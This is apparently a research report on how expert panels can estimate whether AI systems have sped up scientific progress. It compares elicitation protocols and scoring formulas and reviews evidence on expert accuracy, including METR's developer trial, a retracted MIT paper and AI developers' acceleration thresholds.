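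All members should get the same file of evidence, including yearly counts, staff numbers, funding, changes in what counts as a result, and figures for a comparison field. Whoever compiles the file can influence the verdict by leaving things out, so members should be able to ask for more. SHELF facilitators train members in probability and have them practise on a toy problem, which is worthwhile for scientists who have never expressed a belief as a probability distribution.

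### Private estimates and discussion

In all four protocols, members first write down their own estimates. A SHELF facilitator usually asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before the median, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. In Cooke's model, members usually give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

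The protocols differ more in what happens next. Discussion can correct simple misunderstandings. In the session on motor neurone disease, one expert's answers differed greatly from the others' on four questions, which asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages. The answers moved closer together after the experts talked. But people also give way to confident or senior colleagues. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which social influence made people's estimates converge without making them more accurate.

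The IDEA protocol is meant to give a panel the benefits of discussion without the pressure to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to rank emerging issues in biotechnology. Participants scored the issues privately, discussed them, and scored them privately again. The organisers kept the scores anonymous in both rounds and sought agreement only on what the terms meant.

SHELF requires members to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This makes it easier for members to accept a group distribution without publicly giving up their own views, but it can also hide serious disagreement. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* criticises committees and the Delphi method for eliminating uncertainty by forcing agreement. The criticism is fair for a Delphi study that runs until opinions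 converge, but the organiser can instead stop after two rounds and publish the remaining spread of opinion.

| Step | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA | Cooke's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | Private questionnaire | Private | Private | Private, often in an interview |
| Exchange of views | Anonymous written summary | Meeting with a facilitator | Discussion with anonymous estimates | Optional, before the estimates |
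| Final estimates | Private, after one or more rounds | One distribution for the group | Private | Usually no second round |
| Combination | Often the median | Agreement | Average with equal weights | Average weighted by test results |
| Test questions | Not required | Not required | Optional | Required |

The IDEA sequence seems the best starting point for estimating a speed-up factor. Members will need to discuss the records, since few will know every cause of a change in pace, but when the verdict is near a threshold, the panel should report how much its members still disagree.

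### Splitting the verdict into parts

Because a single yes-or-no vote can hide which part of a claim members disagree about, the organiser can ask about each part separately. Let *B* be the pace before the system arrived, *O* the observed pace afterwards, and *C* the counterfactual pace. The speed-up factor is *O/C*. Some members may find it easier to judge *q*, the share of the increase that was due to the system. Then

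C = O − q(O − B), and speed-up factor = O / (O − q(O − B)).

If the pace rose from 10 results to 30, AI must account for 75% of the increase to have doubled the pace. Its share can exceed 100%, because the pace might have fallen without AI. Experts have made such estimates before. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* used expert panels and Cooke's model to estimate how much of the burden of diseases such as hepatitis A comes from food.

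Once a member has settled on *B* and *O*, the counterfactual pace and the share contain the same information, so asking for both is a useful check of consistency. Suppose a member puts the counterfactual pace at 20 and the share at 80%. The pace gives a factor of 1.5, but the share implies a counterfactual pace of 14 and a factor of 2.1. With a threshold of two, these answers lead to opposite verdicts. The organiser should point this out to the member before the second round.

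The uncertainties in the parts are also connected. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* advises researchers to treat estimates with and without a treatment as dependent, because experts are likely to base one on the other. Suppose a panel member puts the observed pace between 24 and 36 and the counterfactual pace between 12 and 18, mainly because they are unsure which results should count. A stricter counting rule would lower both figures together, so the observed pace is twice the counterfactual pace at both ends of the ranges. An analyst who treated the ranges as unrelated would get a ratio anywhere from 1.3 (24/18) to 3 (36/12).

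The order of the calculation can matter as well. Suppose three members give these estimates:

| Member | Observed pace | Counterfactual pace | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 16 | 1.9 |
| B | 24 | 13 | 1.8 |
| C | 36 | 14 | 2.6 |
| Median of the column | 30 | 14 | 1.9 |

Two of the three members reject a doubling, and the median factor is 1.9. But dividing the median observed pace by the median counterfactual pace gives 30/14, or 2.1. Calculating each member's factor first is better, because the median is then a view that some member holds. Forecasters need to know in advance which order the organiser will use.

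### Scoring members on questions with known answers

Cooke's test questions are called seed questions. A member's 5%, 50% and 95% points divide the possible answers to each one into four ranges. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated member should find on average 1 true answer below the 5% point, 9 between the 5% and 50% points, 9 between the 50% and 95% points, and 1 above the 95% point. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula that measures how far a member departs from this pattern:

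T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

*N* is the number of questions, *sₖ* the share of true answers that fell in range *k*, and *pₖ* the expected share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated member would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of ranges.

If a member's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, *T* is 1.78 and the score is 0.62. Such a small departure is common even for a perfectly calibrated member. If the counts are 6, 4, 4 and 6, *T* is 30.0 and the score is about 1.4 in a million. This member's ranges were far too narrow, since 12 of the 20 answers fell outside them and only two should have.

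A member could avoid this by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also scores informativeness:

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), averaged over the questions.

Here *rₖ* is the share of the scale that range *k* takes up. For each question, the scale covers every member's answers and the true one, plus a margin of 10% on each side. On a scale from 0 to 10, a member who gives 2, 4 and 6 scores 0.56. Halving the width of the ranges between those answers, by giving 3, 4 and 5, raises the score to 1.15, about twice as much.

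A member's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Members whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the weighted panel as a whole the highest product. If the well-calibrated member above scored 0.56 for informativeness and the overconfident one scored 1.15, the first would still get about 220,000 times as much weight. Informativeness therefore affects the weights mainly when members have similar calibration.

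Weighting often gives one person all the weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists results for 33 studies, and in 12 of them the weighted panel was identical to its best member. This may be statistically sound, but it would be awkward for a panel verdict, because forecasters who expected the judgement of twelve people would get only one person's.

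The weights can also change abruptly with the choice of questions. In the session on motor neurone disease, the expert whose answers per 100,000 people stood out got no weight. Without those four questions, the same expert would have got 45%, the most of the three. The zero weight may therefore have reflected trouble with the units rather than poor judgement about the disease.

Calleo adds that the standard score wrongly assumes the seed questions are independent. If several questions concern the same surprising year, a well-calibrated expert can miss all of them for the same reason. In three studies Calleo reanalysed, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Using 12 instead of 20 in the formula raises the overconfident member's score from 1.4 in a million to about 400 in a million. That is still very poor, but it is much weaker evidence against this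 member.

### How well the methods perform

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Related seed questions may explain some of the low scores, since up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts in Calleo's simulations also fell below 0.05 on the standard score. Still, taking an expert's stated certainty at face value would be unwise.

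Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted panel had a better combined score than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. The advantage came from narrower distributions. The weighted panel's average calibration was a little worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54.

Researchers have long disputed this result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early comparisons judged Cooke's method by Cooke's own score, on the same questions that had set the weights. Testing on held-out questions fixes the second problem, but the combined score is still Cooke's own. Other researchers had also tried held-out questions, with mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a clear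 advantage in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time, as these researchers did, is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two experts have done equally well, so the weighted panel gives heads a 50% chance. If an analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The reply is convincing about the bias, but the example also shows how much one question can move the weights, which is a worry for a panel with only one case to judge.

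Cooke and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on Cooke's score, the distance between the panel's median and the true answer. Compared with the simplest method, averaging the members' medians, averaging their whole distributions with equal weights cut the error by about 32%, and adding performance weights brought the reduction to about 39%. Most of the improvement came from asking members for their uncertainty and using it, which a panel can do without seed questions.

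Few studies compare protocols directly. Williams and colleagues compared three ways of combining the same experts on ten seed questions. Cooke's model produced the most accurate medians, and SHELF did best on two scores that evaluate the whole distribution. However, there were only three experts, and they had already answered every question alone before the SHELF meeting, so seeing the questions a second time may explain some of SHELF's lead. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* mentions early studies in which IDEA performed well relative to prediction markets. All of these tests used quantities that somebody could eventually look up, unlike the pace research would have had without the AI system.

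### Where could known answers come from?

An ideal seed question is one nobody can answer yet but whose answer will soon be available. The organiser could take such questions from randomised trials of research tools, but the trials would need to be still running or unpublished. Anyone qualified for the panel has probably read the published results, such as how much time AI saved the returning developers in METR's second trial.

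There are also too few seed questions. Cooke's model requires at least ten, and preferably more, and Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. Many trials also test the same few AI models, so experts will tend to err in the same direction when they estimate the results.

The organiser could add other kinds of question. The food price study used past price changes, and a panel on research could similarly estimate next quarter's number of papers or software releases in the field, to test whether members understand its trends. Members could also predict which research findings will hold up when others repeat the study. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that groups using IDEA can do this fairly accurately. That skill is relevant to deciding which results count as progress, but not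 to estimating how fast they would have arrived.

Seed questions could also test counterfactual judgement. The organiser could take an old policy trial, show members only the treated group's results, and ask them to estimate the control group's. Their answers could then be checked against the control group's actual results. Fretheim and colleagues tested regressions in much the same way, by dropping the control groups from eight health trials.

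Panel members who predict the results of single-task trials well may still judge a whole field poorly, because such trials leave out much of what determines how fast a field progresses. For example, a member might correctly predict that a tool saves programmers 18% of their time but not know how much of chemistry is programming.

Cooke and colleagues show that differences between experts are not due to chance alone. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, compared with the two or three studies expected by chance. But this evidence concerns seed questions from the same session and field, so it can't show that the member who best judges twenty short trials will also best judge how five years of research would have gone without the AI system. Seed questions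 may be more useful as training, since a member whose ranges have just missed 12 of 20 answers will probably give a wider range for the speed-up factor.

### Votes, medians and averages near a threshold

Suppose five panel members have to decide whether a speed-up factor exceeds two. Three each give a median estimate of 1.9 and a 40% chance that the factor exceeds two. The other two each give a median estimate of 4 and a 95% chance. A majority vote gives "no" by three to two, and so does the median of the five estimates, which is 1.9. But the average probability is (3 × 40% + 2 × 95%)/5, or 62%, which makes "yes" more likely than not.

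With an odd number of members who vote according to their own estimates, a majority vote and the median estimate always give the same verdict, because the middle member is on the majority's side. The choice is therefore between either of these and averaging the members' distributions. An average uses more of what the panel knows, because it takes account of how sure each member is, but it also gives members a reason to exaggerate. One of the three doubters could move the average from 62% to 54% by claiming to be certain, but could not change the vote that way.

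An organiser who wants an average should average the members' probability distributions rather than their percentage points. The IDEA protocol recommends averaging percentage points for simplicity, although the IDEA primer concedes that the evidence on this is mixed. Suppose one member's 5% and 95% points for the factor are 1.0 and 1.4, and another's are 3.0 and 3.4. Averaging the points gives 2.0 and 2.4, which implies a 95% chance that the factor exceeds two, yet neither member believes that it lies in that range. Averaging the two distributions gives a chance of about 50%, which represents their disagreement much better. In 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke discuss, averaged percentage points were overconfident or otherwise miscalibrated enough to have a calibration score below 0.05.

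### How much does another member add?

Averaging helps because members' errors partly cancel out, which they can't do if everyone makes the same error. Suppose each of *n* members has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of *m* independent members would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent members that the panel is worth:

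m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that any such set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twelve panel members are equivalent to about 1.8 independent members. However many members the organiser adds, the equivalent number stays below 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is two.

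| Members | Worth at r = 0.1 | At r = 0.2 | At r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Correlated errors are common in practice. Wilson's *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (2017) examined all the studies in a large database and found that forecasts improved when the model allowed for correlated errors. According to Williams and colleagues, 93% of the studies Wilson tested had correlations between experts of 0.67 or higher, though not necessarily between every pair in a panel. Their own three experts had correlations of 0.68, −0.02 and −0.63, but ten questions are too few to estimate these well.

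Members of a panel on research pace have many reasons to make the same errors. They have read the same papers and developer claims, and they may all estimate the counterfactual by extending the same trend line. Unanimity is then much weaker evidence than it seems. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 in the variables that determined their errors, all 14 were wrong on about one in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, about one in 66.

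An organiser can lower the correlation between panellists' errors by recruiting people with different backgrounds, but the panellists also have to be competent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared groups of language models that judge which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4 independent judges, while a mixed group of six leading and five weaker models was worth 3.8. Yet the three leading models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number of independent judges a group is worth does not predict how accurate its majority vote will be.

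A chemistry panel is therefore likely to gain more from somebody who knows the field's budgets than from a twelfth chemist who has read the same papers as the other eleven. By the formula, three members whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 are worth slightly more than a hundred equally good members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

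## How accurate and consistent are experts' judgements of a speed-up?

A panel's verdict is accurate if it matches the truth, and consistent if another panel with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. Consistency is easier to study, because researchers only need to give the same material to a second panel. To study accuracy, they need to know the true effect, which nobody knows for a whole field. The best evidence on accuracy therefore comes from smaller effects that a randomised trial can measure.

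Experts' judgements can be consistent but inaccurate. In 2025, 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning predicted how AI tools would change the time that experienced programmers needed for a task. On average, the economics experts predicted that the programmers would take 39% less time, and the machine learning experts predicted 38% less. The programmers took 19% more time.

### METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers

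The experts were predicting the result of a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

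Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, and the average task took two hours. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

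| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI | Approximate speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Economics experts' predictions | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' predictions | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Measured effect | 19% more | 0.84 |

METR later reported that the confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. The developers' estimates after the study put the speed-up factor at about 1.5 times the measured value, and the outside experts put it at nearly twice the measured value. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the experts' error, because they had read a detailed description of the study and Becker and colleagues offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction.

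The developers' estimates after the study are the most worrying for a panel, because the developers had just spent many hours using the tools. A panel member who asks colleagues how much AI has helped them will hear the same kind of estimate.

The error probably arose because each developer did each task only once, so they knew afterwards how long it had taken but not how long it would have taken the other way. They forecast the times they could observe fairly well, with a correlation between forecast and actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. AI did not slow them down on the tasks for which they forecast the largest savings, 33% or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. Becker and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons of small subsets. Still, it looks as if the developers could rank tasks by how useful AI would be but misjudged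 its overall effect on their speed. A panel deciding whether a speed-up factor is above or below two has to judge that overall effect.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including how well the developers knew their code, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI's suggestions. They also found a slowdown when they used the length of the screen recordings instead of reported times. But the result comes from 16 developers doing one kind of work, and the confidence interval almost reaches zero.

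The finding is about the tools of early 2025 and should not be applied to current ones. METR's second trial gave weak evidence of time savings instead, and in METR's later pilot people worked much faster with a newer model than with an older one. The effect has therefore probably changed from a slowdown to a speed-up, and a developer who says that AI saves time may now be right. It is less clear whether people have become better at judging how much time it saves. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study comparing perceived and measured effects for the same people on the same measure.

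### Estimates from people who use AI at work

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. In two of these questions, METR asked how long respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have delivered without it. METR meant these two questions to be roughly equivalent, but the answers differed noticeably, so the same person may give different speed-up factors depending on the wording.

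The median respondent to METR's survey thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The developers in the trial, who worked in nearly the same months, estimated that AI had sped them up by a factor of 1.25, but the measured factor was 0.84, a slowdown. The trial is a good reason to doubt the survey's figure, though 1.3 may still be right, because the survey covered different people and different work and asked about value rather than speed. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who like AI may have been more willing to answer.

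METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates closer to the truth, but they may have lowered them too far. The same could happen on a panel whose members have all read about the trial.

Experts may also have underestimated a speed-up. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR assessed Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

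The surprise may be smaller than it looks. If the pace doubled and AI caused half of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.5 times the old one, so the speed-up factor from AI is 2/1.5, or 1.33. That is barely above Greenblatt's range, assuming he meant AI's contribution alone. The factor is two only if AI caused the whole increase. METR's figure is also a judgement, and METR notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. So this case can't settle whether the experts were wrong.

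### The materials laboratory paper

Experts can also be wrong because the evidence is unsound. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted the paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It claimed that a large American company had introduced an AI tool for discovering materials to more than 1,000 researchers at random. If true, this would have been very close to the trial that nobody can run for a whole field. The Decoder lists the claimed gains as 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. Even at face value, these are speed-up factors of at most 1.44, so they would not have met a threshold of two.

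The paper impressed two of the best-known economists who study technology and work. Lahart (2024), in *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*, an article in the *Wall Street Journal*, quotes Daron Acemoglu, who had recently won the Nobel Prize, as saying "It's fantastic," and David Autor as saying "I was floored." Daniel (2025), in *Will AI help or hurt workers?*, an MIT news item, repeated that both MIT professors had raved about the research. Wishful thinking doesn't easily explain their praise, because the paper, as Lahart describes it, challenged both Acemoglu's doubt that AI would do much for productivity and Autor's more hopeful view of its effect on inequality.

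MIT disowned the paper on 16 May 2025. After a confidential review, it stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", or in the veracity of the research. The author, who was no longer at MIT, had not withdrawn the paper from arXiv, so MIT asked arXiv to mark it as withdrawn. MIT also contacted the journal to which he had submitted it. In the same statement, Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the findings. ArXiv later removed the paper, citing concerns about the data and incomplete requirements for ethical review, as quoted in an editor's note to the Atlantic podcast Good on Paper's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025).

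MIT has not published the outcome of its review, citing student privacy law, so the public does not know exactly what was wrong. Acemoglu and Autor deserve some credit for the correction, since they developed doubts and took them to the university. MIT carried out its review in early February, only weeks after the newspaper had printed their praise.

This case suggests a weakness in panels that meet only once, though a single notorious case can't show how often experts accept bad evidence. A panel on AI and materials science that met in January 2025 would probably have had this paper among its evidence, perhaps as the strongest item, and could have voted before anyone raised a concern in public. Its members would have been experts in materials or economics, and neither expertise would have enabled them to check whether a company's records were real. An organiser can reduce the risk by asking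 for independent confirmation of any single study that would change the verdict.

### Teams that analyse the same data

Analysts can disagree about what sound data show. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees, and asked them whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams reported their results as an odds ratio, which is 1 if skin tone makes no difference and 2 if the odds of a red card are twice as high for darker-skinned players.

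The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The answers varied this much even though the teams had commented on each other's methods before settling on their results. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs explained much of the variation.

If an organiser had picked three of these teams at random as a panel and taken a majority vote on whether the effect was significant, the panel would have had about a 78% chance of voting "yes". Two panels picked separately would have disagreed about a third of the time.

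In a larger study, *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams fitted more than 1,200 statistical models. About a quarter showed a significant negative effect, about 17% showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no clear effect. The teams' expertise, beliefs and decisions, such as which countries and years to include, explained less than 5% of the variation in the results.

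In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) raise a good objection to the pessimistic interpretation of the red card study. They argue that the teams were answering different questions. Some asked whether darker-skinned players get more red cards overall, and others whether they get more than similar players in the same position and league. When Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data with one precisely defined question, the results stayed within a narrow range.

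The objection probably applies to panels on research pace too, since two members who disagree about the speed-up factor may have different counterfactuals in mind. A precise question would remove that source of disagreement. The members still wouldn't know how many people would have joined the field without the AI system, and there is far less data on that than there is in the football records.

### Judging a graph by eye

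Many panel members will look at a graph of yearly results and judge by eye, without fitting a model, whether the line turns upwards after the system's release. Psychologists who treat one patient at a time have long judged treatments this way, by plotting how often a behaviour occurs before and after treatment, and they have tested how well the method works.

Matyas and Greenwood (1990), in *Visual Analysis of Single-Case Time Series*, showed computer-generated graphs to 37 postgraduate students taking a course on the method. Because Matyas and Greenwood had generated the data, they knew which graphs contained a real effect. The students missed only 0% to 22% of real effects, depending on the type of graph. But when there was no effect, they saw one 16% to 84% of the time.

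False alarms were more common when the data were noisy and when neighbouring points resembled each other. Research output has both features. For example, two or three good years in a row funded by one grant can look like a lasting change.

Such false alarms can make most of a panel's positive verdicts wrong. Suppose AI systems really changed the pace of research in 20 of 100 fields, and a panel detects 90% of these changes but also sees a change in 30% of the other 80 fields. The panel would correctly report a change in 18 fields and wrongly report one in 24.

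Analysts agree with each other more than these error rates might suggest. *Interrater Agreement Between Visual Analysts of Single-Case Data* (Ninci, Vannest and colleagues, 2015) combined earlier studies and found an average agreement of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. But analysts can agree and still be wrong, for example when they mistake the same run of good years for an effect.

The conclusions in the August 2026 collection of discovery records were drawn by eye, and METR called them very loose observations. A viewer could easily misread one of its series, the speed of the optimisation software Gurobi. The yearly releases from 2022 to 2025 made the software 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster. A 10% gain in 2026 would look like a sudden acceleration because it would be about 17 times the 2025 gain, but it would be close to the average of the previous four years. METR reports no acceleration in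 this series so far.

A panel with data covering a long enough period can ask for a less subjective test, such as Epoch AI's comparison of fitted curves. This test helps the panel avoid seeing a change in trend that isn't there, but the panel could still attribute a real change to the wrong cause.

### Agreement among reviewers

A panel also has to judge how much each result is worth. Scientists do this when they review papers and grant applications, and they often disagree. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined 48 studies of journal reviewing in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*. The average correlation between reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34, and the average kappa was 0.17.

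The machine learning conference NeurIPS tested its reviewing in 2014 by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. One committee rejected about 57% of the papers that the other accepted.

An agreement rate of 74% sounds respectable, but the conference accepted only about 22.5% of papers, so two committees would often agree by luck. If each accepted that share at random, both would accept a paper 5% of the time and both would reject it 60% of the time. Kappa compares the observed agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*:

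κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) = (0.74 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.26.

The committees therefore reached only about a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance. A panel that reviews many AI systems, few of which are transformative, would likewise show high raw agreement even if its members agreed little more often than chance would predict. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees did only a little better, disagreeing on about 23% of them.

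Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found still less agreement in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two ratings of the same application were on average no more similar than two ratings of different applications. This result is extreme partly because the NIH had eventually funded all 25, and reviewers can't agree much about which applications are better if all of them are good.

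These studies are about quality, which, unlike a speed-up factor, has no correct answer. Two reviewers of the same paper may disagree because one values novelty and the other rigour. But a panel would also have to judge quality to decide whether 116 results in one year represent twice as much progress as 58, or just more results of lower value.

### When can experts trust their intuition?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of expertise. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman had studied confident experts who were wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the same signs tend to precede the same outcomes and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or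 predict political events years ahead meet neither. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition deserves trust, because people can feel sure without having had any chance to learn.

Judging a field's speed-up fails the feedback condition almost entirely. If a panel member estimates that a field would have produced 58 results without the AI system, nobody ever finds out whether the estimate was right. The task largely fails the regularity condition too, because only a few AI systems have had a plausible effect on a whole field, each worked differently, and the systems change so fast that lessons from one may not apply to the next.

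Kahneman and Klein also note that a professional may have real skill in one part of a job and none in another. This describes the developers in METR's 2025 trial. They had spent years on their own projects and found out within hours how long each task took, so their forecasts of task times were useful. But they never saw the same task done both with and without AI, and on average they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. This explanation fits the results well, though the trial was not designed to test it.

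An organiser can ask experts questions they have the skill to answer, then calculate the speed-up factor from the answers instead of asking for it directly. A chemist who has made hundreds of compounds can say how long a synthesis usually takes by hand, and an editor can say whether a journal's standards have changed. Somebody still has to assume what would have happened without the AI system, but that assumption will be visible.

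### Averages and structured evidence

The usual reply to evidence of unreliable experts is that a panel averages out their errors. This is correct for errors that are independent. If two members' ratings have correlation *r*, the averages of two separate panels of *n* members have an expected correlation of

nr/(1 + (n − 1)r).

If individual experts' judgements correlate at 0.34, as Bornmann and colleagues found for reviewers, two panels of three would correlate at 0.61 and two panels of twelve at 0.86. Larger panels are therefore more consistent, but they don't correct errors that all their members share. Among the 88 economists and machine learning experts in 2025, the two groups' averages were within a percentage point of each other, and both were wrong by almost 60 points.

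Better organised evidence can also improve accuracy, at least in simple cases. Fisher, Kelley and Lomas (2003), in *Visual Aids and Structured Criteria for Improving Visual Inspection and Interpretation of Single-Case Designs*, taught people a rule for judging from a graph whether a measure increased after a treatment. The analyst extends lines for the average and the trend of the earlier points past the treatment, then counts how many later points lie above both. If there are more than chance would produce, the analyst reports an increase. With 15 minutes of training, the accuracy of 87 people rose from 71% to 95%.

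The rule needs several points after the change. If each later point has an even chance of lying above the lines when nothing has happened, one high point would occur by luck half the time, but five out of five would occur only 3% of the time. The rule can detect a change but can't measure its size or identify its cause, so the training results support using structured evidence only to judge whether something changed.

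A clear definition also helps. METR reports that in the pilot survey on a threefold acceleration of AI progress, the experts generally assumed that such an acceleration would mean AGI, while the superforecasters were split. They therefore disagreed about the effects on society partly because they disagreed about what the question described.

But an organiser can also produce agreement by settling the disputed point in advance. In the invented field, the choice between two reasonable trend lines decided whether the speed-up factor was above or below two. If the evidence file contains only one of them, the panel may unanimously reach a verdict that the other trend line would have reversed. The file should include every reasonable baseline, even though this will lower agreement.

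### Larger effects

Experts should find it easier to recognise a tenfold speed-up than to tell a factor of 1.8 from one of 2.2. Several of the studies support this. Matyas and Greenwood's students rarely missed a real effect. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, concluded in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones, so at least one extreme was easier to judge. Very large effects also leave less room for other explanations, as the rule of thumb for medical treatments implies.

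Very large estimates may still be unreliable. METR looked closely at the seven people in its survey who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public results of the work in two cases and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. A third person seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. METR was suspicious of two of the remaining four claims and had too little information about the other two.

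In the 2025 trial, the outside experts overestimated the speed-up by a factor of about 1.95, which gives a rough idea of the margin a panel might need. If a panel could be wrong by as much, it would have to estimate a factor of at least 3.9 before saying with any confidence that the true factor exceeds two, and about 20 before saying that it exceeds ten. One trial is a weak basis for this margin, and the typical error for a whole field could be smaller or larger. But an estimate of 2.2, even from a unanimous panel, is too close to two to show that the true factor exceeds it.

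## How do AI developers judge whether their own systems have sped up research?

The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, requires the company to judge whether AI has doubled the pace at which its Claude models improve. Anthropic has no control group, so it relies on benchmark trends, internal data and what its staff report. In November 2026 it announced that it had met this threshold, seven weeks after reporting that its measurements did not show a doubling.

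### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic applies two tests. The first is whether a model is close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. The second is whether the model crosses a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires AI to have caused a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of AI progress. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 met neither test.

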